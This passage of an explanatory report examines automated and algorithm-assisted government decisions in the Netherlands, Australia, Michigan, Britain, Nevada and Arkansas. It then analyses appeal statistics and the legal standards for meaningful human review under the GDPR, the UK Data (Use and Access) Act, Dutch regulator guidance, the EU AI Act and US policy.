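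Nobody archived the memo or mentioned it to the committee that later advised on compensation, according to a draft report by the consultancy PwC, *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021). Government auditors saw the memo in 2020 but left it out of their report. They told PwC that it added nothing new about when senior officials had learned of the problems. The memo came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, according to the record of a debate in the Tweede Kamer.

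The inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. In 2024, a wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy also blamed all three branches of the state. One memo would therefore not have prevented the scandal, and much of the harm had already happened by March 2017. But acting on Palmen's advice could have brought compensation years earlier for the parents in that case.

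### The risk score and the harsh law

The Dutch scandal was only partly a failure of an algorithm. The tax authority used a statistical model to score benefit applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model used whether someone had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory.

The score affected which parents officials checked, but law and policy determined what happened to those parents next. For years, a parent who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

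In the CAF 11 case, the authority targeted parents because they used a particular agency, so a fairer risk score would not have protected them. A fairer score would have reduced discrimination in who was checked, while a less harsh law would have limited the damage to people once they were checked. An official who reports a fault needs to say whether the score or the law is causing the harm, because the person who can change the score usually can't change the law.

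Robodebt had no comparable risk score. Its main flaw was a division that anyone could do by hand. The law was in some ways more lenient than the system, because it based the benefit on actual fortnightly income.

### Why managers didn't act

The Australian government announced savings of $1.7 billion before anyone had properly tested Robodebt. Anyone who stopped the scheme would have had to tell ministers that the money wasn't coming. The royal commission concluded that, because of the focus on savings, stopping "was never an option". The published accounts of the Palmen memo contain less evidence of a financial motive, though compensation would have cost money.

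Secrecy made inaction easier in both countries. Officials at the Department of Social Services usually shared legal advice only when asked, because they feared losing the right to keep it confidential in court. The commission doubted this reasoning because the right belongs to the government as a whole and departments can share advice with each other. In the Netherlands, nobody had archived a memo, so only people who already knew about it could use it.

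Managers also had an understandable reason to discount what staff told them. Staff complain about most new computer systems, often because the software is clumsy or they preferred the old way of working, and an agency can't suspend payments or debt collection every time an employee complains. But Taylor's warning was specific and easy to test, and people with no stake in how compliance officers worked were raising similar concerns. In July 2017 a director at the tax office asked the Department of Human Services to "cease and desist" from using the tax office's data until the department explained how it would use them, but the data-matching continued.

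The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, and that someone tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. Services Australia says it has since trained its leaders in how to escalate problems and created internal procedures for complaints. The commission thought these changes might help prevent a repeat.

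Palmen later became the Dutch state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. In September 2025, officials warned in an internal memo that some parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases. Palmen's ministry said the memo never reached her (de Kruif, *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*).

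## Reviews and appeals, and whether a reversal takes effect

When nobody inside the agency catches a wrong result, the person affected has to object. Suppose a computer stops a man's unemployment benefit and demands repayment because it has credited him with another worker's wages. He gets his money back only if the process works at every step:

1. **Notice.** A letter reaches him in time to object, and before the agency takes any money.
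2. **Reasons.** The letter names the employer and the wages, so he can see that they aren't his.
3. **Internal reconsideration.** An official who didn't make the decision looks at the facts again and can ask him or the employer about them.
4. **Independent appeal.** A tribunal can see how the computer calculated the debt, and can replace the agency's result with its own.
5. **Correction of the record.** Someone removes the wages from every database that uses them.
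6. **Repayment.** The agency returns what it took, including penalties, by a fixed date.

Reviews also need deadlines, or a claimant may win long after he has lost his flat. Continuing his benefit while the case is pending protects him from delay, but if he loses, the agency may never recover the money. It also gives people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal just to keep the payments coming. Both problems are smaller when the agency decides quickly.

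### Fraud findings without notice in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency failed at the notice stage. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system made fraud findings by itself, using preset rules applied to claimants' records. According to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), the system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and some of the claims dated back to 2007. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

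The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a lawsuit over paychecks and tax refunds that the state had seized without due process. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93 percent error rate, comes from an internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims, Bridge Magazine reported. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed. It should not be applied to all 50,000 cases, which would give about 46,500 false accusations. The University of Michigan's technology policy program, STPP (2024), puts the number of people wrongly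 accused at about 40,000.

Two lawsuits led to different remedies. A union, a legal centre and several of the accused settled the first in 2017, when the state was already reviewing its fraud findings. According to one estimate at the time, more than 35,000 people would be entitled to a reversal, and many of them to a refund. The legislature reduced the penalties for benefit fraud later that year.

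The second lawsuit sought compensation. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to it, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval 15 months later. The fund covered only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to the AI Incident Database, and this had to be the first seizure, according to Michigan Public (2022). A worker whose wages the state began taking in January 2015 therefore got nothing from the fund, even if the accusation was false.

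### Reconsideration and tribunals in British disability benefits

Britain publishes unusually full figures on what happens to people who get a review of a decision about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide claims, usually after a health assessment, so the figures cover reviews of human decisions. They are still useful here because they follow the same decisions through internal and independent review.

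A claimant who disagrees with a decision on Personal Independence Payment (PIP) must ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to an independent tribunal. The official who reconsiders the claim relies on the original assessment, according to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*. Scotland's replacement for PIP offers a new determination instead.

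DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Award reviews are checks on people who already receive PIP.

| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
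| Tribunal hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions that claimants appealed | 7% | 4% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

Tribunals rule for claimants far more often than DWP's reconsiderations do, but the two groups of cases differ. Only about a third of people who complete a reconsideration go on to appeal, and they probably have better cases than those who give up.

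A fairer comparison measures reconsideration and appeals against all initial decisions. Reconsideration changed about 3 percent of them, and appeals changed about 4 percent, counting the hearings claimants won and the cases DWP conceded beforehand. Everyone whose decision changed on appeal had already been through reconsideration without getting that result, so reconsideration missed more of the decisions that eventually changed than it caught.

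This doesn't prove that the officials reviewed carelessly, because a tribunal can hear the claimant in person and may receive new medical evidence. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration to collect further evidence, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. It has since fallen to 26 percent in the quarter ending April 2026. Other things also changed over those years, but the rise is what one would expect if officials decide differently when they ask for new facts.

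DWP's concessions before hearings also suggest that the tribunal influences its officials. In almost half of the appeals about award reviews, DWP had confirmed the decision at reconsideration, or changed it too little, and then conceded after the claimant appealed. New evidence may explain some of these concessions. In other cases, officials may have looked more closely because they would have to defend the decision to a judge.

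Independent review is slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that benefit appeals closed between April and June 2026 took 37 weeks on average. The median PIP reconsideration took about six weeks in April, so a claimant who needs both stages can expect to wait about ten months. If they win, the award usually runs from the date of the claim, but they go without the money while they wait. The wait is likely to get longer, because 129,000 benefit appeals were open at the end of June, 63 percent more than a year earlier. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* finds that benefit tribunals now close about half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s.

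### Why appeal success rates are not error rates

As with the Australian aged care reviews, people with a wrong PIP decision have much more reason to appeal than people with a right one, so the hearings don't show that DWP gets 65 percent of its initial decisions wrong.

Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong. Let a be the share of people with a wrong decision who appeal, and b the share of people with a right decision who do. If the tribunal always reaches the correct answer, the success rate is

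s = (e × a) ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

The agency publishes s but usually doesn't know a or b. Two agencies with very different error rates can therefore produce the same appeal statistics.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| People with a wrong decision who appeal | 30% | 7.5% |
| People with a right decision who appeal | 2% | 3% |
| Appeals | 48 | 48 |
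| Successful appeals | 30 | 30 |
| Success rate | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Agency B makes four times as many mistakes, but its clients are less likely to challenge them, perhaps because its letters are harder to understand. From the appeals alone, an outsider can tell only that at least 30 decisions in 1,000 were wrong and at least 18 were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3 to 98.2 percent.

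The PIP figures show that success rates can mislead when used to compare two kinds of decision. Claimants won 80 percent of hearings about award reviews and 65 percent of those about initial decisions, which makes award reviews look worse. But tribunals overturned 1 percent of all award reviews and 3 percent of all initial decisions, which makes award reviews look better. Neither comparison settles which kind of decision is more accurate. After an award review, 93 percent of people keep some award, so fewer of them have a reason to challenge the decision.

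Roughly 7 percent of initial decisions changed after a challenge, counting reconsiderations, concessions and hearings. The share that were wrong may be lower, because some of the changed decisions were reasonable on the evidence available at the time, or much higher, because four in five people never asked for a reconsideration.

In Michigan, the error rate among appealed fraud findings was close to the rate among all the findings reviewed. The auditor's figure of 92 percent came from appeals, in which only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld. The state's own review, which covered both appealed and unappealed findings, gave 93 percent. The rates were similar because almost everyone MiDAS flagged for fraud was innocent, so almost any group of appellants would have had a high success rate.

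### Administrative review at the Home Office

Some people can get only an internal review. People could appeal 17 kinds of British immigration decision until the Immigration Act 2014 cut the number to four. Someone refused a work or student visa can instead pay £80 for an "administrative review", in which Home Office staff check a caseworker's decision for errors. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) reports the findings of a 2025 inspection of this system.

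The reviewer can generally consider only the evidence that the first official had. An earlier inspection concluded that reviewers were good at spotting misapplied rules and overlooked documents, but that reviews were "of little or no value" when an official had refused an application because they did not believe the applicant. Applicants can't easily show that they were telling the truth if they can't add anything to the file.

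Reviewers also can't always replace the result. If they find a mistake in an overseas visa refusal, they send the case back to the unit that made it, partly because they have no access to the computer system that issues these visas. Sometimes the same official decides the case again. An applicant who wins the review still has no visa and has to wait for another decision.

Applicants get between 7 and 28 days to ask for a review. The Home Office originally promised an answer within 28 days, but since 2021 about 90 percent of the main review unit's decisions have taken longer. Reviews decided in June 2025 had taken an average of 185 days for applicants in the UK and 207 days for those abroad. For EU citizens and their relatives seeking to stay after Brexit, the average was 836 days.

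These delays discourage people from using the system. One respondent told the inspectors that students generally make a new visa application even when the caseworker has clearly made a mistake, because their course will start before a review is finished. A new application automatically cancels the review. In one case, a person asked for a review in June 2021 and made a new application in August 2023. In August 2024, the Home Office gave the review to a caseworker, who closed it as withdrawn, so any error in the first refusal will not appear in the statistics.

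David Bolt, chief inspector during the inspection, similarly argued that overturn rates indicate the quality of the original decisions only if the reviews are reliable and dissatisfied applicants think they are worth using.

People who apply from within the UK before their permission to stay runs out generally keep it while they wait for a review, much like continuing someone's benefit. The inspectors noted that this applies whatever the merits of the case, so a slow review can suit someone with no chance of winning. Some people who were entitled to work during the wait had trouble proving it to employers.

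The reviews that people eventually received were mostly sound. Inspectors examined 114 of the main unit's decisions and doubted the reasoning in only one. In the unit's own routine checks, however, only 79 percent of decisions were rated satisfactory, against a target of 90 percent. A separate Border Force team, which handles cancellations at the border, answered about 96 percent of requests within 28 days, but inspectors criticised the reasoning in seven of the 11 decisions they examined, though that sample is very small.

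Restoring the right of appeal would not necessarily produce faster decisions. In the immigration tribunal, cases closed between April and June 2026 had taken 65 weeks on average, though many were asylum claims, which are harder. Judges allowed 38 percent of the appeals they decided. A draft Home Office evaluation estimated that administrative review had saved taxpayers a net £182 million over ten years, mostly by avoiding court costs. But the saving is partly due to how little the Home Office has spent on reviewers, which has kept applicants waiting.

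### Can Nevada's referees still take a fresh look?

In Nevada, a generative AI system from Google drafts decisions on unemployment benefit appeals. Someone who loses benefits can appeal to a referee, an official who holds a hearing and rules on the case. The state had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals when it announced the project in 2024.

Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the system works:

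1. The claimant attends a hearing on Zoom, and software transcribes it.
2. The AI compares the transcript with similar cases and with state and federal law.
3. It writes a recommended decision for a referee.
4. The referee checks the findings and the relevant law.

The tool was originally meant to cut the time a referee spends writing a decision from several hours to five minutes in some cases, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Poor accuracy in testing delayed it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in 2026 that the agency was rolling it out. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same publication, says that the tool is now in use and that claimants can't opt out and may not know about it.

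*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court can't replace the referee's judgment with its own. A claimant who thinks the draft misrepresented what they said therefore can't expect a judge to weigh the evidence again, which makes the referee's check especially important.

A referee who held the hearing has an advantage because they have heard the claimant and the employer, and may have decided whom to believe before opening the draft. A referee who did not attend would have only the transcript.

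Five minutes isn't long enough to check a draft against a transcript. An hour of conversation comes to about 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. In five minutes, a referee could read the draft and compare it with what they remember. They would probably notice if it named the wrong employer, but could easily miss that it left out the claimant's explanation for being late. Writing a decision also makes a referee work through the reasons, and some mistakes only become obvious when the reasons don't fit together. A referee who starts from a well-written draft can skip that work and miss those mistakes.

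Extra staff may help catch errors in the drafts. According to Ground News's summary of the newspaper's report, two state workers verify each draft before the referee signs it, and the contract required a success rate of 90 percent. If one draft in ten is wrong, a backlog of 40,000 appeals would produce 4,000 wrong drafts for people to catch. The verifiers can compare a draft with the law and the transcript, but unless they attended the hearing, they would have difficulty judging who was telling the truth.

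The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, promised that no AI-written decision would go out without human review. If the referee reviewing a draft disagrees with it, staff revise it and the agency investigates what happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive*. The investigations could reveal faults in the tool, but they also mean that disagreeing with a draft creates more work than signing it.

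Referees can still take a fresh look under this system if they heard the case and take the time to reach their own view. But the promised time savings depend on referees often not taking that time. The agency has a good reason to use the tool, because faster decisions would help people who have waited months for money they are owed. But to show that the review is real, the agency would need to know how often referees change a draft's outcome and how many wrong drafts they miss.

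### The Arkansas home care formula

In Arkansas, the person reviewing a case could have every fact right and still miss the error. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person on Medicaid (public health insurance) would receive, up to a limit of 48 or 56 hours a week, depending on the programme. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' discretion with a rule-based formula that sorted people into groups and allotted hours to each group. Nurses could not change or explain the results.

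The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion. A cut that size would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32. One plaintiff, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy.

The lawsuits exposed errors in the software. In 2018 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the vendor had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems. A separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

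An ordinary review would probably have missed both mistakes. An official could read the nurse's notes, confirm that the person had cerebral palsy and see that the computer had the same information. The error was in how the software then used that information, so someone had to compare the code with the formula it was supposed to apply. A reviewer in Australian aged care faces a similar difficulty if all the answers are right but the funding level is wrong.

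On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula after finding that the Department of Human Services had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. According to the department's summary, *Court Ordered Information*, the notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. The ruling did not depend on whether the formula gave people enough care.

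### Reversals that do not last

The Arkansas department could therefore comply by adopting the same formula again through the proper procedure. It proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it within the week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt. The state Supreme Court overturned that finding, five to two. The order had prohibited the formula only until the department properly adopted a rule, and the majority found that the department had done so.

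Stopping the formula also caused problems, because the state had nothing to replace it. Officials said the court's rulings and federal guidance together left them with no way to enrol people or carry out regular assessments. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments. The nurses had made these decisions until 2016, but the department had since built its procedures around the software. After a court stops an automated system, an agency may need months to train people to do the work again.

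The state switched to a different system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the formula, says the new system found 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although the advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Their account is one-sided, but it shows how people who win a case about one algorithm can still lose their care when the state replaces it.

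An automated check can also undo a reversal in a single case, without any official deciding that it should. Suppose the man with another worker's wages on his file wins his appeal, and an official cancels the debt. If the wages stay in the database that the benefits computer consults, the next routine check will find the same discrepancy and create the debt again. He will then have to appeal again, against what looks like a new decision. To prevent this, the agency has to correct the wages in the original record, which may belong to the tax office. If it can't, it needs to mark the entry so that the computer ignores it.

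Some decisions should be reviewed because health can improve or get worse. Most new PIP awards to people aged 25 or over now last four years, with a review after three. But if the next assessor never sees why a tribunal ruled for the claimant, they may repeat the original mistake. If the tribunal's reasons were kept on file, the assessor would at least have to explain what has changed.

A successful appeal may not help other people with the same problem. Robodebt's administrators, for instance, complied with tribunal rulings for the people who won them but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Home Office's review unit sends monthly reports of common errors to the teams that made the original decisions. This may prevent future mistakes, but it doesn't reopen the cases of people who were refused for the same reason and never asked for a review.

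Reopening similar cases should be easier when a computer caused the mistake. Once an agency knows that a formula mishandles cerebral palsy, for example, it can list everyone with the condition, run the corrected formula on their stored answers and write to those whose result changes. Michigan's review of its fraud findings reached people who had never managed to appeal. An agency can't search its records in the same way for every time an official misjudged someone's honesty. Money is easier to return than care. Michigan could refund the wages it had seized, but an Arkansas resident who went without help to wash or dress in 2016 could not get those hours of care back.

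## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Most appeals happen after a decision has taken effect, but European data protection law also regulates how an agency makes the decision. It treats a decision made by software alone differently from one in which an official took part. An agency can change which rules apply just by adding an official, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that official must do.

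### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing them a benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A public agency usually has to rely on a law, because it doesn't make contracts with the people it taxes or pays. That law must contain suitable safeguards.

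If an official takes part in the decision, Article 22 may not apply. But European regulators wrote in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. On this reading, a clerk who reads every file takes the decision out of Article 22, but one who simply approves everything does not.

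Regulators enforce the article. The Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million in October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cut off their income from the app. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

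### When a score is itself the decision

Uber's software acted alone, but the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, involved two organisations, and each could say that it hadn't made an automated decision. A lender turned a woman down after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency for details of how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only a general account and argued that it had supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

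On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA scored her. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Without this ruling, she might not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have said that it didn't make the decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

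The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency. Suppose one unit calculates fraud scores and a caseworker in another unit decides whether to suspend payments. If the caseworker suspends nearly everyone with a score above 80, the score may count as the decision, even though the caseworker signs each letter.

In SCHUFA, the court didn't say how often someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Frequent agreement is also ambiguous evidence, because a careful official would rarely disagree with a very accurate score. But after the ruling, an agency can't rely on the fact that a human formally makes the final decision, because a court can ask what that person usually does with the score.

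### What the person can find out

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

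The court ruled that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It doesn't have to hand over a complex formula, which few people could use. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the organisation says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take that claim to a regulator or court, which weighs the organisation's interest against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

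The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, but it should help officials too. An agency that must be able to explain a fraud score to a claimant can hardly refuse to explain it to its own caseworkers. But the ruling doesn't guarantee that the claimant or the caseworker will find a mistake. For example, a wrong income figure may go unnoticed unless the claimant sees her data, which the GDPR lets her request.

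### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

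The package also had a part on AI, which moved much faster. By June 2026, negotiators had reached a provisional deal only on that part, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law in mid-October, so it appears not to have been amended.

### The British test

Britain inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions this way if they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy, describes this as a change from a prohibition with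 exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. An agency can't fully automate a decision based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or the agency meets further conditions, including a substantial public interest. Whether a disability benefits decision is lawful can therefore still depend on the official's part in it.

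ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, sets out what a human should do for their involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
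- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The human has to review every decision, and the agency should record how they were involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the remaining cases. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement in a decision. The Dutch student grant staff of 1986, who typed in forms while the computer made the decisions, would clearly not meet this standard.

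The draft is less clear about fixed rules. The ICO says that a system isn't making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card. A benefits calculator also applies rules that humans have set, but they are rarely simple, and the results can ruin someone. Robodebt's method was a single division, and if an agency could call that a simple rule rather than a decision, people would lose the safeguards in the kind of case where one mistake in the rules harms thousands. The draft's example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling, so it doesn't settle whether applying fixed rules alone counts as making a decision.

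The ICO published its draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also on the way. In an impact assessment published with the draft, the ICO (2026) acknowledged evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Whether human involvement is meaningful is also the central legal issue in Privacy International's complaint about IPIC.

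### What remains when a human is involved

The British test gives agencies an odd incentive to involve an official just enough to pass it. An agency owes a woman the four safeguards if a computer alone stops her benefit, but not if an official was meaningfully involved, however much the computer influenced that official. She still keeps any ordinary right of appeal.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of British public law can fill part of this gap. In the Tameside case of 1976, a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord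 Diplock held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question.

In Huq's view, an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation has to inquire into the system as well as the case. It should know whether the tool suits this kind of decision and how reliable it is. If nobody has tested a fraud-scoring tool on people with irregular earnings, an official who receives a score for such a person would therefore lack information needed for the decision.

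This is an argument about how courts should apply the duty. The existing standard is lenient, as a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it can be, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more irrational it is to know nothing about the tool's reliability. The threshold would stay the same, but the authority would find it harder to meet. A claimant would still need the money and evidence to bring a court case.

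### The Dutch guidance on authority and time

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers working conditions in more detail. It published final guidance in July 2025, and its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) says that time constraints or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), lists many questions for agencies, such as how many cases staff assess each day and what happens to staff who go against the algorithm.

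Under the draft, officials should do more than check the data that the algorithm used. They should be able to consider other facts and contact the person if something looks odd. For instance, a fraud model might flag an empty address field when the person has a protected address because someone is threatening them.

Permission to overrule the result isn't enough if staff are afraid to use it. Clerks in the Polish job centres rarely questioned a result. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. By the Dutch regulator's standard, this would count against the Polish system, even though its clerks had formal authority to change a profile.

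The regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens doesn't set a minimum review time per case, since simple decisions need less time than complicated ones. But in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation sent to the Dutch tax authority, it warned that a decision could count as solely automated if time pressure stops an official from contributing meaningfully.

That document also applies Article 22 to tools that only choose whom to check. The tax authority used more than 100 of these, the oldest from the mid-1990s, and few involved machine learning. In the regulator's view, an ordinary check after selection doesn't normally affect someone significantly. But it may if the tool picks the same people year after year, such as chronically ill people who have low incomes and deduct high care costs, or if the authority tells others that it flagged them. Any correction to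 someone's tax must come after a meaningful human check.

The tax authority said that a human intervened with more than three-quarters of the tools. The regulator told it to check whether these interventions were meaningful. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the regulator concluded in November 2026 that the authority couldn't show they were. This doesn't prove that staff were rubber-stamping results, because the burden of proof was on the authority and it had no evidence to offer. The authority expects to need several more years to put its data protection in order.

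### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not an official makes the final decision. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that assess eligibility for public benefits or examine visa and asylum applications. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would cover a statistical fraud score but not a calculation like Robodebt's.

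Three articles matter most for human review. Article 14 covers how the system is built, Article 26 covers how an organisation uses it, and Article 86 covers explaining its part in a decision.

| | Duties |
|---|---|
| Maker ("provider") | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its results, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system |
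| Agency ("deployer") | Follow the maker's instructions; appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and suspend it if it poses a risk; keep its logs for at least six months; tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them; explain adverse decisions on request |
| Individual overseer | None directly; the official does the job that the agency assigns |

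The last row is sensible, because it would be unfair to fine an official for a badly designed screen or an impossible workload that she can't fix. But these articles also give her little that she can enforce. If the agency appoints her without enough training, it breaches Article 26, but she still has to get through the day's cases.

Article 86 gives people a right to have an agency explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions that an official made with the system's help, so it is broader than the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision.

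Agencies don't have to comply with most of this yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in May that the EU had agreed a new timeline for the high-risk rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as benefits and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

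The Act overlaps with the two regulators' guidance, but they ask for different things from the official and her employer.

| | ICO draft | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can alter the decision | Can overrule the result without fear of punishment | Can disregard or reverse the result |
| Competence | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Could make the decision herself, and understands the system in outline | Has the necessary competence and training |
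| Time | Reviews before the decision takes effect; no minimum | Has enough for the case; no fixed number of minutes | Not mentioned |
| Information | Data and factors behind the decision | All relevant facts, including those the system lacks | Enough to interpret the result |

All three focus on whether the official is able to correct mistakes. An agency could meet every requirement in the AI Act column without measuring how many mistakes its officials catch.

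### The United States and Canada

American federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by its decisions must also be able to get a human review or appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using systems that didn't, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

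The memorandum replaced a 2024 one after about a year, and a later administration could replace it as easily. It also doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, so it wouldn't have applied to Michigan's MiDAS.

As signed in December 2024, New York State's LOADinG Act barred state agencies from using automated systems in benefits and other decisions affecting people's rights without continuing "meaningful human review". The reviewer had to understand the system and be able to approve, deny or change its decisions. But an amendment in early 2025 appears to have cut the law back to an inventory of AI systems, disclosure of tools used in employment decisions, and protections for state workers' jobs, so the original duty of review is probably no longer in force.

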